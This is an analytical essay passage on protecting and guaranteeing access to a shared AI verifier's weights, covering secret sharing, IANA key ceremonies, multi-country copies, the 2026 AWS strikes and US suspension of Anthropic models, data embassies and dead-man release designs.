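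Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing the key. Three of seven "crypto officers" must present credentials to activate a module. Each facility also keeps encrypted backups of the key. To decrypt a backup, five of a separate group of seven "recovery key share holders" must combine their shares. No officer or share holder may be affiliated with the organisations that run the root.

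Using the key is therefore easier than rebuilding it. A verifier's custodians could copy this design by setting a low threshold for starting the verifier inside an approved machine and a higher one for recovering the key elsewhere. They could also adopt some of IANA's smaller rules. A new key can't enter service until backups have reached every active facility, and if a courier loses track of a backup on the way, the operators must treat the key as compromised. Each recovery share holder must also prove once a year that they still have their share, a rule that would have been useful for the IACR's trustees.

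Two disruptions in early 2020 tested the system. Staff and officers meet about four times a year at a "key ceremony" to sign the material that the root will need over the following three months. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found a fault that blocked access to one of the safes. Davies (2020) told participants in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that the ceremony might move to a complete replica of the facility in Culpeper, Virginia. Instead, a locksmith drilled the safe open, which took two days rather than the few hours everyone had expected, and the ceremony went ahead on 15 February (APNIC, *Drilling for the KSK*, 2020).

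The pandemic was harder to deal with because it affected both sites and nearly all the people at once. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the officers live in different parts of the world to reduce risk. In April 2020 that also meant most of them couldn't travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reported that four representatives sent the staff the keys to their safe deposit boxes, and the staff acted in their place. According to The Register (2020), the staff then made enough signatures for nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could be held.

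While the plan was under discussion, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The objection has some force. In slides from that June, IANA (2020) noted that the facilities are designed to be able to operate in a disaster without the minimum number of representatives, that staff had already drilled out the boxes of two who resigned, and that the conditions for such an emergency "had not been well defined". The officers carry only the keys to the boxes, and their credentials stay in the building, so anyone who controls the building can get round the three-person rule by drilling the boxes open.

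That is acceptable for an organisation that its users broadly trust and that films its ceremonies. Rival states would need something stricter, because C or an occupying army could open the boxes too. Each custodian should keep its own share on its own territory and send it only after its staff have confirmed what the verifier's machines are running. This raises the risk of an outage, because a custodian could refuse to send its share, and drills can't solve that problem.

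The root key's operators also have two fallbacks that a verifier's custodians lack. They can sign months of material in advance, so their policy only requires them to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. Nobody can prepare a verdict before seeing the evidence, and a party that suspects a violation might want an answer within days. The operators can also replace the key if they lose it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) directs them to generate and publish a temporary key if the recovery share holders can't attend. The change would be disruptive, but the internet would keep working. The verifier's custodians couldn't replace a lost key, because the ciphertext opens only with the key that encrypted it.

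### Renewing shares and replacing custodians

A thief can open a 2-of-3 scheme by stealing shares years apart, such as A's in the second year and C's in the seventh. Over ten years, each share has a 9.6% chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves get at least two rises to about 2.6%.

Shamir's remedy is to change the shares without changing the secret. In the worked example, the custodians could replace the coefficient 7 with 3, so that q(x) = 12 + 3x (mod 17). The new shares are 15, 1 and 4. A thief with A's old share, 2, and B's new one, 1, would fit a line that falls by 1 at each step and calculate the secret as 3 instead of 12. If the custodians renew their shares every year and destroy the old ones, the thief has to steal two within the same year, and the ten-year risk falls from 2.6% to 0.3%. Renewal helps only if the thief also loses access, because an agent who still works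 in A's vault will copy the new share.

The custodians may also need to change as states join the arrangement, leave it or fall out with the others. Rebuilding the key on one machine and splitting it again would give the key to whoever controls that machine, as Wong, Wang and Wing point out in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*. Their protocol changes the custodians without rebuilding the key. Each existing custodian splits its share into pieces and sends one to each new custodian, who combines the pieces received into a new share. The threshold can change at the same time, for example from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5.

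In earlier protocols of this kind, a dishonest custodian could send out worthless pieces, and nobody would notice until the new shares failed to open anything. Wong and colleagues added mathematical checks that let new custodians verify their shares on arrival. When the old and new groups have no members in common, the checks reveal that something is wrong but not immediately who is responsible, so the process may have to restart with a different set of old custodians. In the worst case, this takes two restarts from a 2-of-3 scheme and nine from a 3-of-5 scheme. B could use this to delay its removal but not to prevent it.

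No protocol can force a former custodian to destroy its share. Suppose A, B and C hold shares in a 2-of-3 scheme, and D replaces C. If B and C both secretly keep their old shares, B can buy C's and rebuild the key, even though both shares are officially void. Shamir observed that a share is deleted only when even the departing custodian can no longer access it. A and B would therefore want witnesses when anyone destroys a share, and they should keep the shares in devices that cannot export them without detection.

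In April 2024, the root key's operators replaced two of the seven recovery share holders and reissued the recovery cards, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

### MacAskill's proposal to split weights among states

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed using secret sharing to protect the weights of advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for an international organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body set up to run communications satellites. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making AI chips, such as the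 Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

The project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt its model weights, give each founding member a part and allow decryption only if two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the proposal, names Shamir's scheme as one possible method. The aim is to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. With nine founders, this would be a 6-of-9 scheme, so no state could decrypt the weights alone and any four could block decryption.

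MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the proposal's details. He has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all, for reasons unrelated to secret sharing.

Giving each founder one share would not match the treaty's voting rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore veto a release. But with one share each and a threshold of six, any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it. This could be solved by giving the United States four shares and the others one each, and raising the threshold to nine. Decryption would then need the United States and at least five others.

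A deeper problem is that a model has to be in one piece to run. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, a machine briefly reassembles the signature key, uses it and destroys it. An AI model, however, needs its weights in readable form for as long as it runs. MacAskill's plan puts half of the project's computing power in the United States. If American troops entered a data centre there while the model was running, the shares held in London and Tokyo would not protect it.

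MacAskill also wants the data centres to have kill switches that the leader of each founding member could use. This makes the split considerably more useful, because if another member shut the machines down in time, the readable weights would be lost from memory and restarting the model would take six founders. For a verifier, however, such a switch would let B stop any inspection on its own.

Splitting suits a verifier better than it suits MacAskill's AGI, which would presumably serve customers day and night and so nearly always be in readable form somewhere. A verifier that carried out 20 one-day inspections a year could be in readable form for only those 20 days if its operators wiped the machines after each inspection. But the custodians would have to cooperate 20 times a year instead of once. At the 0.725% chance of an outage for 2-of-3 shares, they would fail to start the verifier about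 once in seven years even if all of them were willing, and each request would give B another chance to refuse. Leaving the verifier running would avoid those refusals but give a thief all year to attack it, so protecting the running copy would then matter more than splitting the stored ones.

### Ciphertext that nobody can recall

If someone steals the root signing key, its operators can tell everyone to stop trusting it. They can also retire a key before anyone steals it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the operators switched to a new key on 11 October 2026 and plan to revoke the old one in January 2027. Revoking an encryption key doesn't protect ciphertext that someone has already copied. When the password to an encrypted WikiLeaks file became public in 2011, anyone with a copy of the file could decrypt it. Renewing the custodians' shares doesn't help either, because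 the key stays the same.

The cipher can also fail. Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2007) warn in *POTSHARDS* that someone who has copied an encrypted archive only has to wait until codebreaking methods can decrypt it. Their example is the American cipher DES, which experts considered secure in 1976. By 1999, it took less than a day to crack a DES message. An archive can re-encrypt its files with a stronger cipher, but this doesn't protect copies already taken.

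They therefore built a storage system that uses no encryption. POTSHARDS splits the data themselves into shares and sends them to independently managed archives, so no advance in codebreaking can help a thief who has too few shares. The designers also criticised PASIS and similar systems because an insider at one archive could work out which shares to steal from the others, and might take them slowly enough over several years to escape notice. In POTSHARDS, each share points to several candidates for the next one, and only one is right. A thief who guesses wrong finds out only after collecting enough shares to attempt a reconstruction, and the extra requests should attract attention.

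This disguise would do little to protect a verifier, since its few custodians would all know who held the other shares. The rest of the design could work, but restoring the weights could be slow. The 2007 prototype read and wrote 2.5 to 5 megabytes a second, so a two-terabyte verifier would take five to nine days to restore. Modern machines working in parallel would be much faster, but each custodian would still have to store a share as large as the whole file, and custodians would have to exchange terabytes instead of a few bytes at every renewal.

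Whether splitting the weights instead of the key is worthwhile depends on how long the weights have to stay secret. Storer and colleagues had medical and legal records in mind, which may be sensitive for many decades. If the parties replace their verifier every year or two, the danger from blind spots that an old version shares with the current one should fade within several years. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key will very probably remain unbroken that long. A leaked key or a fault in the encryption software is more likely than a broken cipher, and splitting the weights would not remove the risk from faulty software or careless custodians.

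The parties can limit the damage from a leaked key by encrypting each site's copy with a different key and splitting each key separately. A thief who learned the key to C's copy would still need C's ciphertext, because that key would not decrypt a copy stolen from B's site. Losing a key would also disable only one copy. Above all, the custodians should guard the ciphertext. They should publish it or hand it out freely only if they are willing to rely on its key staying secret for as long as the weights matter.

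## Placing copies in different countries and with different parties

Parties can spread copies of a verifier across sites to guard against accidents, attacks, or a decision by a site's controller to refuse access. A controller is anyone who can order a site shut or opened, such as the host government or the company that runs the building. A distant copy survives a fire or missile that destroys the main site, but only a copy under a different controller protects against a refusal, since a shared controller could close both sites.

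Suppose that when A needs a verdict, each site has a 5% chance of being out of action by accident and each controller has a 10% chance of refusing. With one site, A has a 14.5% chance of getting no verdict. Adding two more sites under the same controller lowers this only to 10%, because it removes nearly all the risk from accidents but none of the risk from refusal. With two sites under separate controllers who decide independently, the chance is 2.1%, and with three such sites it is 0.3%. If two of those three controllers are allies who always decide together, the chance rises to 1.5%.

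### Four layouts for A, B and C

The table compares four ways to place plain copies. In the last, the sites may be far apart, but C controls all of them.

| Layout | Who can deny whom | Who can read the weights | Controllers who must act to cut A off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy with C | C can deny A and B | C | One (C) |
| One copy each with A and B | Neither can deny the other; together they can deny C | A and B | No other controller can |
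| One copy each with A, B and C | Nobody can deny any of the three | A, B and C | No other controller can |
| Three sites under C | C can deny A and B | C | One (C) |

The last column covers orders and refusals but not sabotage or bombing. It also measures only access to the model, not whether others will accept its verdict. If A runs its own copy and announces that B has cheated, B can reply that A altered the copy or gave it false evidence. With a copy at C, both sides could repeat the check there in front of witnesses. C could close that site, but A would still have the result from its own copy.

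None of the four layouts makes A independent of C while keeping the weights from B. Adding neutral states comes closer. If C, D and E each hold a plain copy, A loses access only if all three refuse. But three governments can then read the weights, and B needs only one of them to pass on the file.

The three states could instead store encrypted copies, with the key split among all five states so that any three could reconstruct it. Cutting A off would still take three states, and B would need help from two others to decrypt a stored copy. However, the state hosting the running copy could still attack the machines it runs on.

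### A plain copy in a rival's hands

If B receives a plain copy, it has the weights and doesn't need to steal them. This doesn't breach confidentiality, since the parties authorised it, but B can search the verifier for blind spots as freely as a thief could. The agreement could forbid such tests, but A would have little chance of detecting them. Confidential computing would be a weak safeguard if the hardware were in B's own building.

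B's copy doesn't improve A's access either, because A can't count on it in a dispute with B. A benefits only from the copy in its own territory and accepts B's copy so that both are treated equally. In the example above, A's own copy would cut its chance of getting no verdict from 14.5% to 5%, because A never refuses itself access. But B would then be certain to have the weights. If A needs one verdict a year, A gains from this arrangement only if B's having the weights would do less than a tenth as much harm as one missed verdict.

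A private copy of the verifier would help B even though B helped to design it, because knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't reveal which inputs will fool it.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Events in 2026 tested how well having several sites under one controller protects users. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. A nearby explosion damaged a third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

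AWS designs its service to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three physically separate zones, which Fortune (2026) reports are within 100 kilometres of each other. This separation protects against a fire or a local power cut, but the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they use the zones of a region as backups for one another. The third zone kept working, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*.

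Moving to a neighbouring country was also risky. On 2 March the software company Kong was moving its services to two healthy zones in Bahrain (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). In April a second zone there failed, and the whole Bahrain region went offline. The database company MongoDB then told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not recover data held only in that region.

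Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that on 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could withstand.

Customers with copies farther away did much better. Most resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The business news site EnterpriseAM restored its website by moving it to another AWS location and filling the gaps from local files. A verifier's parties couldn't recover as easily as AWS's customers, who could rent machines elsewhere. Even with a distant copy of the weights, the parties should run the verifier only on chips that both sides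 have inspected.

Distance must therefore be judged by what an attacker can reach. The nationality of a site's owner also matters, since it made sites in two countries targets. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. If C kept the verifier in a building run by an American company, a war that involved neither A nor C could destroy it.

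Drives can also survive the destruction of a site. Firefighters, soldiers and repair crews may then come and go for months before an inspector can count the drives. This is another reason the parties should encrypt every stored copy, even at a site they trust.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three months after the strikes, users around the world lost access to two AI models without any damage to a data centre. Anthropic, an American company, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was given only to selected organisations for defending software against attack.

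On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Formally, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any of them access. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026).

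The order affected many more people than it named. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union (EU) was offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

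Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that the order was justified, saying the technique revealed only flaws that weaker models could also find.

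On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations but kept the controls on Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Only American organisations regained access at this stage. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to its international partners.

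This was the fourth layout in practice. Customers could reach Fable through Anthropic's own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but a single letter to one company cut off all these routes. A second American company with its own copy might have offered little more protection, since Lutnick could have written to both. To protect against an order like this, A needs a copy controlled by someone the US government can't command.

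Legal safeguards worked too slowly to help. The head of the US export-control agency later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), says the claim that access to a model counts as an export is new and contradicts three of the agency's own advisory opinions. A customer sued on those grounds on 23 June, but users had already been without the models for 11 days, which is too long for a state that needs a verdict from the verifier within 72 hours.

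The government would probably have a stronger case for stopping a copy of the weights from leaving the country than for stopping foreigners from querying the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question releases a model's technology, but says that access to the weights probably does. A party that wants a copy abroad should therefore get it there before a dispute begins. American export rules also cover later transfers between and within foreign countries, so a host could still face legal threats over a copy it already had. But the host would have the weights and the machines, and could decide whether to obey.

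Fable came back with an additional safety filter, which Anthropic worked with the government to train. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Such a change is an ordinary product update for a commercial service, but it would be a problem for a verifier. If C's government closed the verifier and offered to reopen it with a new filter, A would have to choose between no verifier and one it hadn't approved. A government can thus force a change to the system by denying access to it, and A would need time to inspect that change.

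The case is an imperfect guide to a treaty verifier. Anthropic's customers had commercial contracts, whereas states could agree never to issue such an order, and breaking that promise would have diplomatic consequences. The order also affected American users, which gave the US government a reason to end it quickly. A verifier has few users, all known by name, so its controller could cut off A alone. The parties could reduce the temptation to do so by designing the site so that any shutdown affects both sides, although B might accept losing access too if it had something to hide.

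*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the United States can cut allied users off from a leading model overnight. It predicts that such cutoffs will strengthen calls elsewhere for home-grown AI. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) says it is doubtful that most governments can build such models, and suggests that their real choice may be how to manage their dependence. States that share a verifier can also keep a copy of it, because they need only one finished model and not an industry that can produce new ones.

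A company can also withhold a model without being ordered to. In September, Anthropic reportedly declined to give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, although similar American bodies received it (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If a private laboratory keeps the only master copy of the verifier, both the laboratory and its government control it.

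### State data abroad

Some governments already keep copies of essential data in other countries. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy", a set of Estonian servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. The servers hold copies of records including the population register and the land register, so the government could keep operating if an invader seized the data centres in Estonia.

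The agreement makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and they may not search or seize the servers. The two governments wrote these protections into a new agreement because existing diplomatic law didn't clearly cover a server room. Luxembourg could still break the agreement by sending in police or cutting the power, but it has had little reason to, since both countries belong to the EU and NATO. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence of how a host would behave in a serious dispute with its guest.

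A and B could set up a joint data embassy for the verifier in C. C's officials would have no right to enter, and the doors would open only to representatives of A and B together. C would lose the legal power to inspect or remove the machines, but it would still be physically able to do so. Either rival could also keep the other out by refusing to come, so the machines should be able to run for long periods without a visit. If A alone had a data embassy with a plain copy, that copy would be protected from attacks on A's own territory, but A could also study the weights there in private.

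Ukraine had to move state data abroad in a hurry. Its law required important state data to stay in the country until parliament relaxed the rules about a week before Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile attack hit a government data centre. By then, officials had begun copying state records to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe, and Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland to help. Amazon said it had helped move more than ten petabytes by the end of the year, about 5,000 times the size of a two-terabyte verifier.

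Getting permission to move the data was therefore a bigger obstacle than its volume. TeleGeography describes the same difficulty in the Gulf in 2026, where rules requiring data to stay in the country stopped some AWS customers from moving theirs abroad. The parties sharing the verifier should agree in advance which copies may cross which borders and who can order a move.

The parties should be much more cautious about imitating the evacuation itself. For Ukraine, losing the land register would have been far worse than letting a foreigner read it. But a hurried transfer of a verifier's weights would give thieves a good opportunity, because strangers would handle the drives and nobody would have time to check the seals. The parties can avoid this by placing encrypted copies abroad in peacetime.

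Ukraine also accepted dependence on American companies to reduce the danger from Russian missiles. That was a good choice in 2022, but A couldn't make the same choice if B were the United States.

### Two repositories for smallpox virus

Governments took the opposite course with smallpox virus. In the mid-1970s, more than 70 laboratories held samples. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, but in 1978 the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Her death added urgency to a World Health Organization (WHO) campaign to reduce the number of stocks. Laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by 1984 only two authorised repositories remained, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia moved its stock to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994, and WHO teams regularly inspect both sites.

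The reasoning resembles the case against a third plain copy. Each extra laboratory added little to what researchers could learn but was one more place from which the virus could escape. With two repositories, neither superpower depended on the other for access.

The choice of custodians is a less useful precedent for a verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and each kept its own stock, as A and B do in the second layout. Both already had the virus, and neither used it to check the other's honesty. The main purpose of reducing the number of sites was to prevent accidents and keep the virus from others. A verifier's parties also have to keep the weights from each other, so keeping two copies would make sense only if neither rival held one in readable form.

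Counting authorised sites also made smallpox seem better contained than it was. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was one of the virus's two official custodians. Inspections of the authorised repository couldn't have ruled this out. In 2014, US government staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and tests showed live virus in two of them.

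WHO's members have debated destroying the last two known stocks of smallpox virus since the 1990s and have repeatedly put it off. One argument for keeping them is that researchers may need live virus to develop drugs and vaccines in case someone else has a hidden stock. The same suspicion could undo an agreement to limit copies of a verifier. If one party came to believe that another had a secret copy, it would have a strong argument for holding one too, even if the belief was wrong.

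### Suppliers that distant sites share

Copies in three countries under three governments can still depend on one company or state. Chips are the clearest example, because the supplier's government can restrict how they are used even at sites it doesn't own. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends to data centres in third countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from using remote access to get round limits on shipping chips.

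Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which might otherwise be plausible hosts for a neutral copy.

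The rule's data-centre provision concerns companies, and the United States could exempt a verifier it had agreed to. But if China and the United States shared a verifier that ran on American chips in Singapore, the United States could hold up replacement chips without asking Singapore or touching the weights. The installed chips would keep working for a while, and a stock of inspected spares at each site would give China more time to find another supplier.

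A supplier can cut sites off faster through software. A key service may check a chip's certificates with the manufacturer over the internet before it releases the key to a running copy. If every site uses the same manufacturer, that company, or a government that can give it orders, could block restarts at every site on the same day. The parties should keep signed copies of the certificates and any software licences at each site, and agree beforehand how long a site may use them without an update.

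Using different manufacturers at different sites is a more thorough remedy, but it has drawbacks. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the same weights may occasionally give different verdicts in borderline cases. A and B would have to test the verifier on each type of chip and agree which verdict counts. They would also have more kinds of equipment to inspect for hidden flaws.

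Contracts and diagrams won't reveal every shared dependence, as the effects on the undamaged UAE zone showed, but a rehearsal can uncover more. Inspectors could disconnect one site from all outside services for a week, restart its machines and run a harmless model of the same design on them. If something failed, they would trace the missing service to its supplier and add that supplier to the list of those who can cut A off.

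## Releasing a copy automatically when access is denied

Even with copies in several countries, B might persuade every host to refuse A at once. The parties could guard against this with a dead-man release, in which custodians hand over a copy of the weights, or the key to one, when an expected signal stops. This would let A regain access to the verifier, and the prospect of a release may deter B from blocking access. But an accident could also stop the signal, and nobody can take back the weights once custodians have released them.

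### The parts of a dead-man release

The idea comes from railways, where a train brakes unless the driver keeps a pedal or handle pressed. Braking by mistake is safe because the train can start again. Releasing the weights is permanent, so the verifier's parties have to be much surer that something is wrong before it happens.

Suppose that C runs the verifier and A has a ciphertext copy on its own territory, without the key. A release could then work as follows:

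1. Every week A sends the verifier a test case, and the verifier returns a signed answer. This answer is the signal.
2. If an answer doesn't arrive on time, a timer starts.
3. If the next week's answer is missing too, the release begins.
4. Five custodians, each with a share of the key, confirm that the answers are missing. At least three of them send their shares to A.
5. A recovers the key, decrypts its copy and runs the verifier itself.

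The hardest part is getting a reliable signal that access has been denied. The custodians can't rely on either party's word, because A could falsely claim a refusal to get the weights, and C could refuse A while reporting that access was normal. They should therefore see both the request and the answer. A could give them its sealed request to forward to C, and the verifier's machine could return its signed answer by the same route. A then couldn't fake a refusal by sending nothing. C might still answer test requests and refuse real ones, so the two kinds should look alike from the outside.

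Much of the research on dead man's switches concerns cryptocurrency, whose owners want their heirs to receive the keys only after they die. Prost (2022), in *Inheritance and Blockchain*, objects that such a switch demands constant vigilance, and that an owner who is in a coma or has technical trouble can't reset it. A state can reduce the burden of vigilance by automating a weekly test, but technical trouble could still prevent a reset.

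### Deterring a denial

Without a release, B may lose little by pressing C to close the site. With one, the same pressure would give A a private copy in which to search for blind spots. Suppose that blocking a check is worth G to B, that A's getting the weights would cost B an amount L, and that the release works with probability r. If the release comes too late to rescue the blocked check, B gains from blocking only if

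G > r × L

With r at 90%, the threat deters B if L is more than about 1.1 times G. B will make its own estimate of r, so custodians who seem likely to back down weaken the threat even if they would in fact release the copy.

The threat works only against denials that last longer than the timer. If the copy is released after two weeks without access and B needs ten days to clear out a laboratory, C can close the site for ten days and then reopen it.

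Who receives the weights also matters. If the custodians published them, B would get a copy too and might welcome the release. Sending them only to A keeps the threat effective against B but gives A a reason to provoke a denial.

### How long to wait

Suppose that accidents stop the weekly signal 2% of the time. If the custodians release the copy after one missed signal, the chance of a false release within a year is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%. If they wait for two misses in a row, the chance for any pair of consecutive weeks is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. A year has 51 such pairs, so the yearly chance is about 2%. In general, when the result is small, the yearly chance is slightly below 52 × q^m, where q is the chance of a miss and m is the number of consecutive misses required.

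| Misses in a row before release | False release in a year | False release in ten years | Wait after a real denial begins | False release in a year if faults persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost certain | Up to 7 days | 42% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 7 to 14 days | 23% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 14 to 21 days | 12% |
| 4 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 21 to 28 days | 6% |

The second and third columns assume that accidents in different weeks are independent. This is unrealistic, because a cut undersea cable can take weeks to repair and a war can interrupt signals for months. In the last column, accidents still stop 2% of signals, but each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another the next week. A three-miss rule then misfires about 300 times as often as it would if accidents were independent.

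Each added week of waiting lengthens a real outage by a week. Suppose a real denial occurs in one year out of ten. With independent accidents, waiting for a third miss is worthwhile if a false release would do more than about five times as much harm as a week without the verifier. Waiting for a fourth is worthwhile only if a false release would do more than about 260 times as much harm. If faults persist, the threshold for a fourth falls to about 1.7 times. Parties who expect long interruptions should therefore set a longer timer, even though each added week gives them less protection than the simple formula suggests.

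Sending the signal by a second route can work better than waiting for a second miss. If the signal goes by both cable and satellite, and each fails independently in 2% of weeks, both fail in 0.04% of weeks. A rule that releases the key after one week with no signal would then release it by mistake in about 2% of years, the same as a two-miss rule with one route, and A would get the key a week sooner. The failures might not be independent, however, because a war could cut both routes.

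A weekly signal is too slow for a party that needs a verdict within 72 hours. If the signal were daily and three misses in a row released the key, the release would come within three days. If misses were independent accidents, this rule would release the key by mistake in about 0.3% of years. But a single fault can cause all three misses, and faults that last three days are far more common than faults that last three weeks.

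C could also get around a rule that counts only consecutive misses by refusing A every other week. The custodians could instead act after any four misses within ten weeks. If accidents are independent, they alone would trigger this rule in roughly 0.05% of years, and C could refuse A in at most three weeks out of any ten without triggering it.

Even a correct release can turn out to be unnecessary. The US order that cut users off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days, long enough to trigger a two-miss rule and perhaps a three-miss one. If custodians had released a copy during that time, it would have remained available after the government withdrew the order.

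### Four ways to build the switch

| Method | What opens it | How to stop it beforehand | Who could open it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | A long calculation | Impossible once A has the puzzle | A, with faster chips |
| Threshold committee | Enough members hand over their shares | Enough members refuse | Enough members acting together |
| Blockchain switch | A missed check-in on a public ledger | Check in on time | The holders of the shares or keys |
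| Human escrow agent | The agent's decision | Persuade the agent | The agent |

A time-lock puzzle hides a key behind a calculation with a known number of steps. In the usual design, the solver squares a number repeatedly, and each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more machines doesn't shorten the wait. Faster chips do shorten it. If A's chips were three times as fast as the designers expected, a 30-day puzzle would take ten days.

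Li, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Send Message to the Future?*, regard this as the critical weakness of puzzles. Some designers have tried to use Bitcoin's network as a clock, because the network adjusts the difficulty of its own puzzles to produce a new block of transactions every ten minutes. Li and colleagues found that blocks took 9.8 minutes on average over a year, but that a block was more than twice as likely to take one minute as ten.

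For the verifier, the bigger problem is that A can solve the puzzle whether or not anyone has denied access. Giving A a new puzzle and a newly encrypted copy every month wouldn't help, because A could still solve the old puzzle and decrypt the old copy.

A threshold committee relies on people instead of the calculation. *ETHTID* (Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, 2021) describes one for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The committee members generate a key jointly, each holding only a part, and publish their parts at an agreed time. Nobody may have the key before then, and everybody must eventually get it. Members lose a deposit if others prove that they cheated. Stengele and colleagues calculate that the scheme is practical with more than 200 members. The verifier's parties would have to change the requirement that everybody gets the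 key, since they would want only A to get it.

Blockchain switches add the missing signal. Stengele and colleagues describe Kill Cord, in which the owner of a secret postpones its publication by checking in with a program on the blockchain. A similar project, Kimono, appeared in 2018, but its developers seem to have abandoned it by 2021, which shows a risk of relying on a switch for years. Prost describes Sarcophagus, a design better suited to the verifier. The owner encrypts the file first with the recipient's key and then with the key of a paid custodian, and has to renew the outer layer by set dates. If the owner misses a date, the custodian removes the outer layer, and only the recipient can remove the inner one. A custodian who opened the verifier's outer layer early still couldn't read the weights without A's help.

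Unlike a puzzle or ledger, a human agent can judge why a signal stopped. But Prost notes that a lawyer who holds many clients' keys becomes a target for thieves and a single point of failure. Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, tries to keep the human judgement while limiting what any one person can do. The recipient and several custodians each hold a separate secret, and software needs all of them to unlock the asset. A notary or another trusted party first confirms that the agreed event, such as a death, has happened. Before then, a custodian can cancel the arrangement by destroying its secret, without the asset having to be encrypted again.

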